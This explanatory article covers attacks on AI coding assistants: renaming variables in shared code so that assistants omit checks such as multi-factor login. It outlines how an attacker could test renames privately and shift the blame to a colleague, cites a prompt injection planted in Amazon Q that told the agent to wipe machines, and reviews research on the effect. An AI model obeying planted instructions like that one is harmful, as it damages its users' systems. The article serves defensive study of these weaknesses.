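# How renaming variables in shared code can make AI coding assistants leave out security checks

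## How coding assistants use code written by other people

An AI coding assistant sends a developer's request to a language model, along with code from near where the developer is working, and returns new code. The material sent with the request is called the context. Models imitate the context by following the project's style, calling its existing functions and repeating its coding patterns, which is much of what makes an assistant useful in a large codebase. When several people contribute to a project, a good part of the context for any one developer's request is other people's work.

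Suppose a developer renames one variable in a file that the whole team shares. The program runs exactly as before and its tests pass, so nobody has a reason to object. Later, a colleague asks an AI assistant for a search page. The assistant uses the shared file as context and writes code that lets a site visitor slip commands into the database query. Before the rename, the same request produced safe code. In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a very similar case with GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, though GitHub appears to have fixed that instance since. They call the technique cross-origin context poisoning, which means altering code from one contributor or source so that an assistant writes worse code for someone else.

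### One request, step by step

A hypothetical web application lets customers manage their accounts. For anything sensitive, the company requires multi-factor authentication, a login that needs two or more kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a device. A developer opens the file with the account functions, types the first line of a new function, `change_recovery_email`, and adds a sentence describing what it should do.

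An unfinished function can serve as a request to a coding assistant, even if the developer hasn't asked for anything. The first version of *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants working inside the editor query the model at each triggering event, such as a new line of code or a new comment. In a chat window, the assistant queries the model when the developer sends a message.

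The assistant next collects context, starting with the rest of the open file. It may add pieces of other files open in the editor, earlier turns of the chat, and files that the code imports. GitHub (2023) described an early version called "neighboring tabs", in which Copilot compared the code around the cursor with every file open in the editor and added the matching pieces to the prompt. Its engineers tested different thresholds for a match and got the best suggestions with a very low one, so even loosely similar code could be included. Copilot did not consider who had written the code when selecting it.

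The assistant then puts all of this into a template written by its makers, with a fixed instruction such as "complete the code at this location". The model receives one long string of text containing the instruction, the unfinished function and several fragments of code. Štorek and colleagues observed that nothing in the string indicates who wrote each fragment or how far to trust it. In the constructed example, the string might contain both a colleague's function that checks for the second login step and a helper that somebody copied from a public repository two years ago.

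The model continues the text, and a setting called temperature controls how random its choice of words is. Štorek and colleagues recovered the temperature for some of the products they examined: 0 for Copilot's completions, 0.1 for its chat, 0.01 for an assistant called Continue and 0.2 for one called Cody. At such low settings the same prompt gives nearly the same code every time, which developers like. It also means that if altering the context changes the output once, it will probably do so again for the next person with a similar prompt.

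Finally, the developer reads the suggestion and accepts, edits or rejects it. GitHub describes developers accepting predicted changes as they type, which leaves little time to ask why the assistant suggested them. Once the developer saves the accepted code to the project, the version history lists that developer as its author, not the colleague whose rename influenced the suggestion. Štorek and colleagues consider this a large part of the danger because a malicious contributor can shift the blame to someone else.

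After someone merges a rename into the main version of a project, colleagues receive it the next time they update their copies. Some tools search a central index of the repository as well as local files, and the rename reaches that index sooner. GitHub says its index typically includes the latest changes within seconds of a user starting a new conversation.

### Agents search in rounds

This kind of completion involves one round of collection, one prompt and one answer. A coding agent is a coding assistant that itself searches files, edits them and runs commands over many steps, and its context grows as it works.

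*How Copilot understands your workspace*, a page in the documentation for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, gives the example of an agent asked to add error handling to a payment service. The agent might search by meaning for code about payments, then search by exact text for the project's existing error-handling patterns. It might also trace where other code calls the payment functions, look for related configuration and test files, and read the files that seem relevant before making its edits. After each search, it reviews the results and decides whether to search again.

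Three features of this loop matter to someone worried about a rename. First, what the agent finds early on affects what it looks for next, so a name in one file can become the search term that leads to another, or fails to. Second, the agent takes in more code than the list of opened files suggests, because every match from a text search enters the conversation even if the agent never opens the file it came from. In a small project, the agent can take in the entire workspace. Third, the agent can read code from outside the project. VS Code gives agents tools to search other repositories on GitHub, for instance to see how an upstream library does something. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents routinely clone public repositories, install packages and fetch example code from the web, so strangers' code can shape the output.

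An agent that reads ten files has more chances to come across a misleading name, but also more chances to find the team's proper security helper and use it, so it is not always the more exposed of the two. The documentation warns that the search may miss relevant files and advises developers to point to the important ones themselves.

### What seven assistants sent to their models

Vendors describe in general terms how their assistants collect context. To see what left the developer's machine, Štorek and colleagues routed the traffic of seven assistants through mitmproxy, a program that records what passes between an application and a server. They then carried out various coding tasks and read the prompts.

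All seven coding assistants in the survey (GitHub Copilot, Cody, Codeium, Continue, Cursor, Replit and Tabnine) automatically used the file the developer was editing. All but Continue also used other files in the same project, and Copilot and Cody used code from other projects as well. Developers could add files by hand, and some products let them add a whole folder or codebase at once, but these controls could only add material. None of the seven gave users a way to view, limit or log the context the assistant had gathered, which is the survey's most quoted finding.

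The survey describes products as they stood in March 2025 or earlier. Although the paper came out at a conference in July 2026, the same survey appears in the March 2025 version by Štorek and colleagues. Two of the seven products in the table have since changed names. Codeium became Windsurf, as the company announced in *The Next Chapter*, and its editor has been called Devin Desktop since June 2026, according to Real Python's *Devin Desktop*. Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, with a rewritten interface, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

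The claim about limiting context was too broad even when it first appeared. In November 2024, GitHub's *Copilot content exclusion is now generally available in IDEs* (2024) announced a setting that keeps chosen files from informing Copilot's suggestions in other files. Only administrators on business plans controlled the setting, so an individual developer could fairly have said that no such control existed. GitHub lists the Edit and Agent modes of Copilot Chat in VS Code and other editors as unsupported, and notes that the editor may still indirectly pass along some information about an excluded file, such as the types of its symbols. In September 2026, GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced that exclusion had been extended to those two products. Cursor used a file listing what the agent must not read, but Cursor's *Ignore files* warned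 that terminal commands and outside tools might still read the listed files.

Viewing and logging have changed more. VS Code's *Debug chat interactions* describes a panel that shows, for each exchange with the model, the system's instructions, the developer's prompt, the files and symbols in the context, and the output of every tool the agent ran. A second panel, still in preview, keeps a chronological record of a session that the user can export. Recording is not retroactive, so a developer has to switch it on before the session. Companies can also send records of model calls and tool use to their own monitoring systems, as VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* explains.

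The 2025 finding no longer holds as written for Copilot in VS Code, but that may not be true of the other six, and each would need to be checked. The newer controls also work file by file. A team can exclude a folder of secrets because nobody needs the assistant to imitate it, but the assistant is of little use without access to shared application code. The debugging view shows a developer which file went into a prompt, but the developer still has to check the version history to find out who last renamed a variable in that file.

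### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

A semantics-preserving change is an edit to source code that leaves what the program does unchanged. Here is a function from the constructed example, before such an edit:

```python
def can_export(session):
    mfa_passed = session.code_ok
    if not mfa_passed: return False
    return session.is_owner
```

And after it:

```python
def can_export(session):
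    flag = session.code_ok
    if not flag: return False
    return session.is_owner
```

Both versions refuse a user who has not entered the code from the device, and both then check that the user owns the account. The variable's name does not affect how Python runs the code, but changing `mfa_passed` to `flag` removes a human reader's clue to why the check is there. A name that a programmer chooses for a variable, function, parameter or class is called an identifier. Language models, like human readers, rely partly on identifiers to infer what code is for.

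Renaming is one kind of semantics-preserving change. Another is reordering independent statements, such as two assignments that do not use each other's results. A third is replacing one form of control flow with an equivalent one, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or swapping the two branches of an `if` and reversing its condition. Štorek and colleagues also count adding harmless extra code. They changed only identifiers in their experiments because there are far more possible names for a variable than ways to rewrite a loop, and because each replacement is a small step that a search program can apply, count and undo.

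The label "semantics-preserving" is a claim about a particular edit in a particular program, and it can be false. In the example above, `mfa_passed` is safe to rename because it exists only inside the function. The other names are riskier. If someone renames `can_export`, every file that imports it under the old name will fail unless the same edit updates them all, and the maintainer of a public library cannot see who imports it. Renaming the parameter `session` would break any call that passes it by name, as in `can_export(session=s)`. Another part of the program may look up `code_ok` at run time with a string, as in `getattr(session, "code_ok")`, or write it out as a field name that another system expects. A new name can also collide with one already in use, and the program may then keep running but behave differently. Štorek and colleagues had their search program skip replacements that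 would cause such collisions.

Chang and colleagues checked each renamed file in four ways: a token-by-token comparison, a text comparison using the version-control tool Git, a compilation check and a manual review. These checks are good evidence that only names changed, but weaker evidence that behaviour stayed the same, because Python looks up many names only when the program runs, so a file that refers to a name that no longer exists can still compile. The researchers also required all strings to stay unchanged. This stops an attacker from adding text through them, but it means that a lookup like the `getattr` call above still uses the old name. The manual review has to catch such errors. An attacker also has reason to avoid them, since a rename that breaks the build draws attention.

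### Who could make such an edit

Štorek and colleagues assume a malicious contributor with commit rights (permission to add changes to the shared repository). The attacker can learn from issue trackers and feature requests what colleagues will work on next. Companies tend to settle on one or two assistants, so the attacker can install the same one, record its prompts with the same kind of proxy the researchers used, and test renames privately until one works.

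People with commit rights have done damage before. The researchers cite the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library on which many Linux systems depend. The contributor behind it had spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust before the backdoor was discovered in 2024. An attacker with commit rights could write a flaw directly, but a rename is easier to deny. A reviewer who reads the attacker's change finds a rename and no flaw, and the flaw appears later under someone else's name. Renaming is also less reliable, because a colleague has to make roughly the expected request to the assistant, with roughly the expected context, and then accept the result. Štorek and colleagues concede that a rename that works in one context may not work in another.

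An attacker who publishes code for others to copy does not need commit rights. Chang and colleagues study an attacker who publishes a file with altered names on GitHub and waits for developers to bring it into their own projects. This attacker does not know which agent or model the victim uses, or even what language the victim writes prompts in, and cannot influence what the victim asks for. However, one published file can reach many agents.

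Renaming a variable can make an assistant leave out security checks even if nobody intends harm. A colleague who shortens a variable name because it looks clumsy makes the same kind of edit as an attacker, but without testing how it affects the assistant.

### Prompt injection and training-data poisoning

Renaming a variable differs from prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will process, though people who first hear of the attack often confuse the two. In July 2025 an outsider planted a prompt in the published code of Amazon's Q coding assistant, instructing the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. Steven Vaughan-Nichols reported the case for ZDNET, and Amazon withdrew the affected version. Injected instructions can also sit in a project's documentation, or in the rule files that tell an agent how to behave. In each case, a reviewer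 who finds the instruction will recognise it. Chang and colleagues note that defences which separate trusted instructions from untrusted data do not directly address renamed variables, because the altered name is ordinary data and contains no instruction.

Training-data poisoning happens much earlier, when an attacker plants material in the code a model learns from, and its effect persists after training. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Roei Schuster and colleagues added crafted files to the training data of code-completion models, which then recommended an insecure mode of encryption. The researchers could limit the effect to the code of a chosen project or developer. Chang and colleagues cite work in which identifiers in the code being completed triggered a poisoned model's bad suggestions.

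Cross-origin context poisoning doesn't change the model or need access to its training data. The rename takes effect only when an assistant includes the altered code in a prompt, and changing the name back removes the effect from the next prompt. A poisoned model, by contrast, stays biased until someone retrains or replaces it. In both cases, insecure code that developers have already accepted stays in the project until someone finds it.

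## How a login without its second factor can pass every unit test

Suppose the hypothetical company from the last section now needs a login function. Customers who have enrolled a device must give a one-time code from it as well as their password, while everyone else needs only the password. The example is constructed, and so is the fault in it. A correct version is seven lines long:

```python
def log_in(email, password, code=None):
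    user = find_user(email)
    if user is None or not check_password(user, password):
        return None
    if user.mfa_enrolled and not check_code(user, code):
        return None
    return start_session(user)
```

The function looks up the account and stops if the account doesn't exist or the password is wrong. If the customer has enrolled a device, it also checks the code. It starts a session only after these checks pass. A session is the record that keeps a browser logged in between pages.

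An assistant might produce this instead:

```python
def log_in(email, password, code=None):
    user = find_user(email)
    if user is None or not check_password(user, password):
        return None
    return start_session(user)
```

This version reads well. The function still takes a `code` parameter, so a login page that sends a code keeps working, but the function ignores the code. Anyone who has a customer's password, perhaps from another site's data breach, can log in with it alone.

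The table gives the results of five tests on each version. The customer has enrolled a device in every test except the third, which has no customer.

| Login attempt | Required result | Both checks | Password only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct password, correct code | Session | Session | Session |
| Wrong password, correct code | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Unknown email address | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
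| Correct password, no code | Refusal | Refusal | **Session** |
| Correct password, wrong code | Refusal | Refusal | **Session** |

Both versions pass the first three tests, so a team that had written only those tests would get the same results from each.

A team needs both of the last two tests, even though they look like duplicates. A programmer might begin the second check with `if user.mfa_enrolled and code and not check_code(...)`, adding `and code` to avoid an error on an empty field. The function would then refuse a wrong code but let in a user who leaves the field blank.

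### Why those two tests are easy to leave out

A feature description for this login might read: "Customers log in with their email address and password, plus a code if they have enrolled a device." A developer who turns that sentence into a test writes the first row of the table. Developers add the second and third rows out of habit, because any login can receive a wrong password or an unknown user. The description only implies that the login must reject an enrolled customer who gives no code, because it covers what customers are supposed to do.

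Test data can also hide the fault. The quickest way to create a test account is to give it only an email address and a password. Such an account has no enrolled device, so the second check never applies to it, and a correct password alone should produce a session. A suite could run fifty login tests on accounts like this without detecting that the check is missing.

Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, is misleading here. The first three tests run every line of the password-only version, so it scores 100%. They never reach the second `return None` in the correct version, so it scores lower. This happens because a coverage tool can only count lines that exist. A tool that warns about unused parameters would flag `code`, which the unsafe function never reads, if the project has that warning switched on.

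### Four outcomes for generated code

The tests in the first three rows are functional tests, which check whether the code does what the developer asked for. The last two are security tests, which check whether the code refuses forbidden or hostile input. Running both kinds on a piece of generated code gives one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Test results | A login function with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
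| Does not build | The code fails to load, so no test can run | Imports a helper that does not exist |
| Incorrect | Fails at least one functional test | Refuses a correct password and code |
| Correct but exploitable | Passes every functional test, fails at least one security test | Starts a session after the password alone |
| Secure | Passes every test of both kinds | Refuses a missing or wrong code |

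Developers usually notice the first two, because something they wanted doesn't work. Correct but exploitable code gives them what they wanted.

The boundary between the second and third outcomes depends on the team's tests. If the ordinary functional suite includes "correct password, no code", the password-only login counts as incorrect and somebody soon fixes it. Whether a login counts as secure also depends on the tests. None of the five tests in the table checks whether a customer can use the same code twice, so the seven-line version could pass them all even if `check_code` accepts a code that an attacker has just watched the customer type.

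Success rates from studies of renaming attacks can't always be compared directly, because the studies count different outcomes as successes. When Štorek and colleagues tried to make models write vulnerable code, they counted only code that passed all the functional tests and failed at least one security test, which is the third outcome. In separate experiments, they counted any output that failed a test, which is the second. Chang and colleagues counted an attempt as successful when a scanner reported the target weakness at medium severity or higher. That criterion doesn't require the code to work, so some of the code they counted may be incorrect as well as exploitable.

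### What kind of weakness this is

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public, numbered list of types of software weakness, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The entry closest to the password-only login is CWE-304, "Missing Critical Step in Authentication". It covers products that implement an authentication technique but skip a step, which weakens the authentication. MITRE traces this weakness to the implementation stage, when someone turns a security design into code.

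MITRE's *CWE-308*, "Use of Single-factor Authentication", covers a product that relies on one factor where the situation calls for more. MITRE traces this weakness to the design. The company in the example had decided on two factors but the code checks only one, so the fault belongs under CWE-304. If nobody at the company had thought of a second factor, the same five lines would belong under CWE-308. In practice the two overlap. MITRE's real-world example for CWE-308 sounds much like a missing step, because a chat application skipped a validation step when a central login service was switched on, which effectively removed the second factor.

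A third entry, MITRE's *CWE-306*, covers important functions with no authentication. It fits badly because the faulty login still checks the password.

Shipped products have had this fault. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a database of flaws in particular products. Its record *CVE-2024-7745 Detail* (2024) describes versions of the file-transfer product WS_FTP Server that let users skip the second factor and log in with a username and password. The product's maker, Progress Software, filed the flaw under CWE-304. GCVE's *Missing Critical Step in Authentication*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 83 flaws under the same entry. One, added in October 2026, is in TSplus Remote Access, where the login failed to apply the result of the second-factor check correctly. A unit test that only confirmed that the program had called the check could pass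 on a login like that. The WS_FTP record doesn't mention AI-written code, and programmers can make this mistake without AI.

### When the second factor is compulsory

CWE-308 depends on whether the situation calls for more than one factor, and for US government systems NIST has written rules on that. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), also known as SP 800-63B-4, define three authentication assurance levels. The requirements are in the chapter NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*:

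| Level | Factors | Resistance to phishing |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | One is enough; services should offer more | Not required |
| AAL2 | Two distinct factors | Services must offer at least one resistant option |
| AAL3 | Two distinct factors, including a cryptographic key that cannot leave its device | Required |

Federal agencies must use at least AAL2 whenever they make personal information available online. A password plus a one-time code from a device supplies the two factors for AAL2, but the service must also offer customers a phishing-resistant option. At least one factor must resist replay, which is why the reused code in the earlier example matters. NIST wrote the guidelines for government systems. At the hypothetical company, the missing check is a fault because it breaks the company's own rule.

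Even at AAL2, a password alone is sometimes acceptable. NIST recommends that a session end after at most an hour without activity and after at most 24 hours overall. If only the inactivity limit has passed, the service may let the user back in with a password or a biometric check, together with the secret that identifies the existing session. A well-run codebase can therefore contain a legitimate function that checks only the password, quite possibly in the same file as the login. An assistant that copied that function for a first login would leave out the second factor, and a reviewer would have to know whether the new code was for a first login or for resuming a session.

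### What assistants leave out when nobody is attacking

Assistants omit protections from login systems even when no name is misleading. *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, July 2026) evaluated authentication code from five assistants, counting GitHub Copilot twice because it was used with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then 4.6. The other three were Google Antigravity, Cursor, and OpenAI Codex.

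Each assistant had to build a small web application with a landing page, a registration page, a login page and a dashboard for logged-in users. The researchers used four prompting strategies. The basic prompt asked for a clean authentication system and didn't mention security. The secure prompt added the word "secure" to the same text. The NIST-based prompt included a list of rules from SP 800-63B. For reprompting, the researchers gave the assistant the same rules and its own earlier code, told it to list what was complete, partial or missing, and had it fix the gaps.

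The researchers checked the source code of all 20 applications against a list of protections, then attacked running copies. They tried guessing passwords in bulk, reusing stolen session cookies and forging requests from another site. They also inspected the security settings that each application sent to the browser. The counts here come from their results and show how many of the five assistants included each protection.

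| Protection | Basic | Secure | NIST-based | Reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries that keep user input separate from commands | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Account lockout after repeated failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Logout after a period of inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Protection against requests forged by another site | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Every application handled database queries safely, even under the basic prompt and with the libraries that usually do this forbidden by the researchers. That protection takes a single line of code. The missing protections were lockouts and timeouts, which require the application to remember earlier events and apply a rule across several pages. Three of the five assistants (Antigravity, Cursor and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5) never set the browser security headers the researchers looked for, whatever the prompt.

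The results from Singh and colleagues support reasonably well the broad finding that asking for a working login doesn't reliably produce its protections. They give weaker support to the paper's conclusion that a single prompt is not enough and that iterative reprompting is strictly required. The study reports one result for each combination of assistant and prompt, so we can't tell how much would change on a second run. Reprompting also gave the assistant a second attempt at the code, and the study didn't test a second attempt without the NIST rules. All three prompts for new code, including the one with the word "secure", also told the assistant to keep things "simple and straightforward", which may have discouraged extras.

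The study recorded multi-factor authentication only as one line, "MFA support", in its list of protections. It was absent from all 15 applications built with the basic, secure and NIST-based prompts, and results after reprompting were mixed. The researchers don't discuss the line, and none of their live attacks tried to get past a second factor, so the study doesn't show whether the second factors that did appear would have worked.

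Those 15 absences also differ from the constructed example, in which the company has already decided that enrolled customers need a code and the new function omits that required check. The basic and secure prompts described a login with an email address and a password, and the assistants built one. The NIST-based prompt covered multi-factor authentication at some length, but it also had the assistant choose an assurance level for the application. Because AAL1 allows a password alone, an assistant could follow that prompt and leave out the second factor.

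Developers don't necessarily make up for what the assistant leaves out. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, had 44 professional developers complete two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without any AI tool. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox through Google's authorisation system. With Copilot, the developers' code worked more often but wasn't significantly more secure. Only two participants mentioned security in their prompts, even though the researchers had told everyone they would assess it. Many didn't recognise that their finished code was insecure. The study's Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model well behind those of late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed. But if a tool raises the share of code that works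 without raising the share that is secure, more of its output will work but be insecure.

This makes it harder to blame a rename for any particular missing check. Assistants also write logins without a lockout when nobody has renamed a variable. Researchers testing the effect of renaming first have to establish what the assistant writes with the original names. Chang and colleagues had the agent complete each unmodified file ten times and kept only the files in which the target weakness never appeared.

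### No experiment has yet shown a rename removing a second factor

No published experiment appears to show a rename causing an assistant to leave out a multi-factor check. The constructed example is an inference from experiments on other checks. Chang and colleagues targeted four weaknesses, none of which concerns authentication: command injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and unsafe handling of stored data. The three cases that Štorek and colleagues describe in detail involve missing checks on input and output.

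Those three cases are the best reason to take the inference seriously. In each, the model's code worked but lacked a defensive step that the model had included before the rename. The two versions of `log_in` differ in the same way. If a changed name can make a model leave out a check on a web address, there is no obvious reason it couldn't also make the model leave out a check on a login code.

There is a decent argument, though, that renamed variables are rather unlikely to make an assistant leave the second factor out of `log_in`. Developers rarely ask for input validation, so the model has to add it unprompted, and a small change in the surrounding code may be enough to make the model omit it. A second factor is a feature with its own screen and its own parameter. A developer who asks for a login "with a one-time code for enrolled customers" has put the requirement in the request, and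 the effect of a renamed variable in some other function would have to outweigh that explicit instruction.

A function like `change_recovery_email`, from the previous section, looks more exposed. A developer who asks for it will probably describe the change of email address without mentioning multi-factor authentication. The assistant can then learn that sensitive changes need a second step only from the surrounding code, where renaming `mfa_passed` to `flag` would remove a clue. The inference that renaming leads to a missing check is more plausible here, but it hasn't been tested directly in this case either.

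The gap may exist partly because a missing second factor is harder to test for. Chang and colleagues could use off-the-shelf scanners because each of the four weaknesses they studied involves a dangerous operation that a scanner can recognise. A missing second factor leaves no such operation in the code, and whether it counts as a fault depends on the company's rules, so a researcher would have to write the security tests by hand.

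The experiment would be simple. A researcher would give an assistant the same request many times, with the original file as context in some runs and the renamed file in others, and run tests like those in the login table on all the code it wrote. A third group of runs with neutral renames would show whether the effect depends on the particular name or occurs with any rename. The researcher could then repeat the experiment with the second step stated in the request, to see whether the effect persists when the assistant doesn't have to infer the rule from the surrounding code.

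## Why a different name changes the code a model writes

The two versions of `log_in` are identical up to the end of the password check. The next word is `if` in the correct version, which then checks the one-time code, and `return` in the faulty one, which issues a session without that check. Names elsewhere in the context can affect which word a language model writes.

### One token at a time

Language models read and write text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given all the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. Each step uses the distribution

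`p(y_t | context, y_<t)`

where `y_t` is the next token, `y_<t` is the part of the answer already written, and the context here includes the request itself. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole function. Every token in the context is an input to every step, including the tokens that spell a variable's name.

Renaming `mfa_passed` to `flag` doesn't change how a Python function runs, because the standard compiler turns local variables into numbered slots. A language model, however, receives different tokens for the two names, and nothing in its calculation forces two programs with the same behaviour to produce the same probabilities for the next token. Training on code that repeats the same patterns under many names can bring those probabilities closer together, but it doesn't guarantee that they match.

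### How a small shift can remove a check

The numbers in this example are constructed. Before it calculates probabilities, a model gives each token a raw score called a logit. If `if` and `return` are the only candidates, the probability of `if` depends on its lead *d* over `return`:

`p(if) = 1 / (1 + e^(-d))`

With the original names in the context, `if` leads by 1.2, which gives it a probability of 77%. Renaming `mfa_passed` in a nearby function lowers the lead by 1.5, to −0.3, and the probability of `if` falls to 43%.

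Whether the developer gets the check depends on how the software picks the token. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of 0, always takes the token with the highest score, so it produces the check every time before the rename and never afterwards. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and at a temperature of 1 the rename raises the risk of a missing check from 23% to 57%. At other temperatures, the software divides the lead by the temperature before applying the formula. The table shows the chance that the model writes the check, including a case where the rename shifts the lead by only 1.0.

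| Lead of `if` over `return` | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (original names) | 100% | 99.8% | 77% |
| 0.2 (shift of 1.0) | 100% | 73% | 55% |
| −0.3 (shift of 1.5) | 0% | 18% | 43% |

Under greedy decoding, a shift changes the output only if it takes the lead below zero, but under sampling any shift changes the risk of a missing check. The middle column uses the temperature that Štorek and colleagues recovered for Cody. At that temperature, an assistant would leave out the check in about one in 400 attempts with the original names, and in more than four in five after the larger shift.

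Real models choose among many thousands of tokens, and they can write the same check in several ways, for instance inside a helper function. But an early choice is often hard to undo. Once the model has written `return start_session(user)`, the function ends there, so a check on a later line would never run on that path.

Greedy decoding isn't always available. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says developers can set that model's temperature only when its reasoning is off. When a model has this restriction and its reasoning is on, the sampling columns are the better guide.

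### Brittleness and suggestion

A rename could shift the model's scores for two reasons. One is brittleness, meaning that the scores depend on surface details of the input, so any unfamiliar name may disturb them. The other is suggestion, meaning that the scores depend on what names imply about the code's purpose. Renaming `mfa_passed` removes some of that information, and a name that marks a value as trusted or already checked by earlier code implies that no further check is necessary.

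The explanations make different predictions about what happens when somebody replaces a helpful name.

| New name | If models are brittle | If names carry suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, such as an unrelated word | Frequent changes, some harmful and some helpful | The old clue disappears, and the new word may add a stray one |
| Neutral, such as `value1` | Some changes, perhaps fewer because such names are common | The old clue disappears and nothing replaces it |
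| Suggestive, implying that a check has already happened | No more harm than from any other ordinary-looking name | The most harm, in the direction the name implies |

Both explanations can be true, and the attack results look like a mixture of the two. Averaged over the six agents that Chang and colleagues tested, suggestive names produced the target weakness in about 31% of attempts, random names in 12% and neutral names in 7%. Research outside the attack literature helps to separate the two explanations.

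### Edits with no meaning

In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) tested prompt edits that no reader would take as a hint. Three open coding models wrote solutions in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python to tasks from CWEval, a set of programming tasks each with a functional test and a security test. The researchers edited every token of every task description in 18 ways: six changes of one character, six of three characters, and six swaps for a similar token. They used greedy decoding, and repeated runs on the unedited prompts gave inconsistent test results in only 2 of 324 cases, so random variation explains very little of any change in the results.

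One task asked for a function that unpacks an archive. DeepSeek-Coder's original answer included a check to prevent files from being written outside the destination folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description, the model left the check out. Some edits had the opposite effect. In another task, garbling the words "user ID" made Qwen3-Coder add an input check it had previously omitted. Overall, the edits weakened security more than they improved it.

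How often this happens is less clear, because the study's main measure is the share of weakness types for which at least ten edits changed the result. Prompts averaged between 100 and 146 tokens, with 18 edits at each position, so a typical task had roughly 1,800 to 2,600 edited versions. Ten is less than 1% of those. At most of the sensitive positions, only a few of the 18 edits changed the result, which fits the logit example if most edits shift the scores slightly and few reverse the lead. Even on the unedited Python tasks, only 39% to 56% of the models' answers were both functional and secure.

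The effect also appeared without greedy decoding. The researchers drew ten answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 and used a statistical test to separate real effects from sampling noise. They found significant effects for every combination of model and language.

A rename consistently changes every occurrence of a name in the surrounding code, whereas each of these edits changed a single occurrence of a word in the request. A stray letter in a parameter name can also make the description wrong. The study is good evidence that a tiny change can remove a guard, but it doesn't measure how often a rename would.

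Sternfeld and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict, before a model wrote any code, whether that code would pass both tests. The classifiers used the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, a long list of numbers the model computes as it processes the text. The researchers scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability of ranking a random passing case above a random failing one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUC was 0.753 for weaknesses in handling untrusted input, which developers usually fix by adding a validation step, and 0.674 for weaknesses that developers fix by changing a single choice, such as the encryption algorithm.

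The researchers think the model determines the overall shape of a function before writing it, but chooses individual settings only when it reaches them. A second-factor check is also an extra statement, so whether the model writes `if` or `return` may be partly determined before the first line of `log_in` appears, though this is an inference from other weaknesses. The researchers also sorted the weaknesses into the two groups by hand, apparently knowing the scores, so the gap between the groups needs to be confirmed on new tasks.

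*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) found similar fragility in models used for hardware design. Two small models wrote formal statements of how a circuit should behave. Adding redundant parentheses to the circuit's code made 21.8% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 27.0% of the other's. Redundant parentheses contain no hint about what the code is for, so brittleness is the natural explanation.

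Neutral renaming made 10.2% of the first model's correct answers wrong, and 19.5% of the second's. Because other answers went from wrong to right, the first model's average accuracy fell by only one point and the second's rose by almost ten. Anyone who judges a rename by average accuracy could therefore miss the security checks it removed.

### Renaming variables in vulnerable code

In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained to repair vulnerable C and C++ functions. They took ten cases that the models had repaired correctly and renamed the local variables by hand to natural alternatives, such as `size` for `len`. The models then failed to produce an equivalent repair in 40% to 70% of cases.

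One function ran a decoder and stored the result in a variable named `plenbytes`. The correct repair was to stop if that value was negative, before using the decoded data, and a model called VulMaster added this check. When the variable was renamed to `nbytes`, VulMaster inserted an irrelevant function call and left the vulnerability in place. Both names plausibly describe a number of bytes and neither implies that the value is safe, so the meaning of the names probably doesn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model had tied the repair to a particular name instead of learning the rule.

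It is easy to read too much into the 40% to 70% figure, which comes from ten cases that one researcher judged by hand. Every case started out correct, so renaming could only make the results worse. The three models are specialised repair tools that learned by imitating human patches, and are much narrower than a general coding assistant. Their training data also included other functions from the projects they were tested on, which makes memorised patterns more likely.

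A larger test found a smaller effect. The team renamed the first local variable in each function to a random string and measured how closely each model's repair resembled the human one, but not whether the repair worked. VulMaster's score fell by 14.75%. The team's own model, trained with rewards for similar program structure as well as similar text, fell by 3.39%. But the two models started at about 12 and 31 out of 100, so the drops were roughly 1.7 and 1.1 points.

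Earlier benchmarks had already found this sensitivity in ordinary code. ReCode (2023) applied more than 30 kinds of change to function names, descriptions, syntax and formatting, and the models of the time then produced working code less often. It didn't test security. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites that result alongside another from 2023, in which models trained to fill gaps in code kept their predictive ability after renaming.

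### Names that point somewhere

To test whether names suggest particular code to a model, researchers need names with a specific meaning, so they can check whether the model's errors match that meaning. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in one piece of code with names from an unrelated piece. They also made versions with similar names and versions with placeholders such as `var0`. In one experiment, four models received the start of a function, with no description of its purpose, and wrote the rest. The table shows how often the completed code passed its functional tests.

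| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 61% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62% | 52% | 58% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86% | 83% | 89% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 76% | 84% | 73% |

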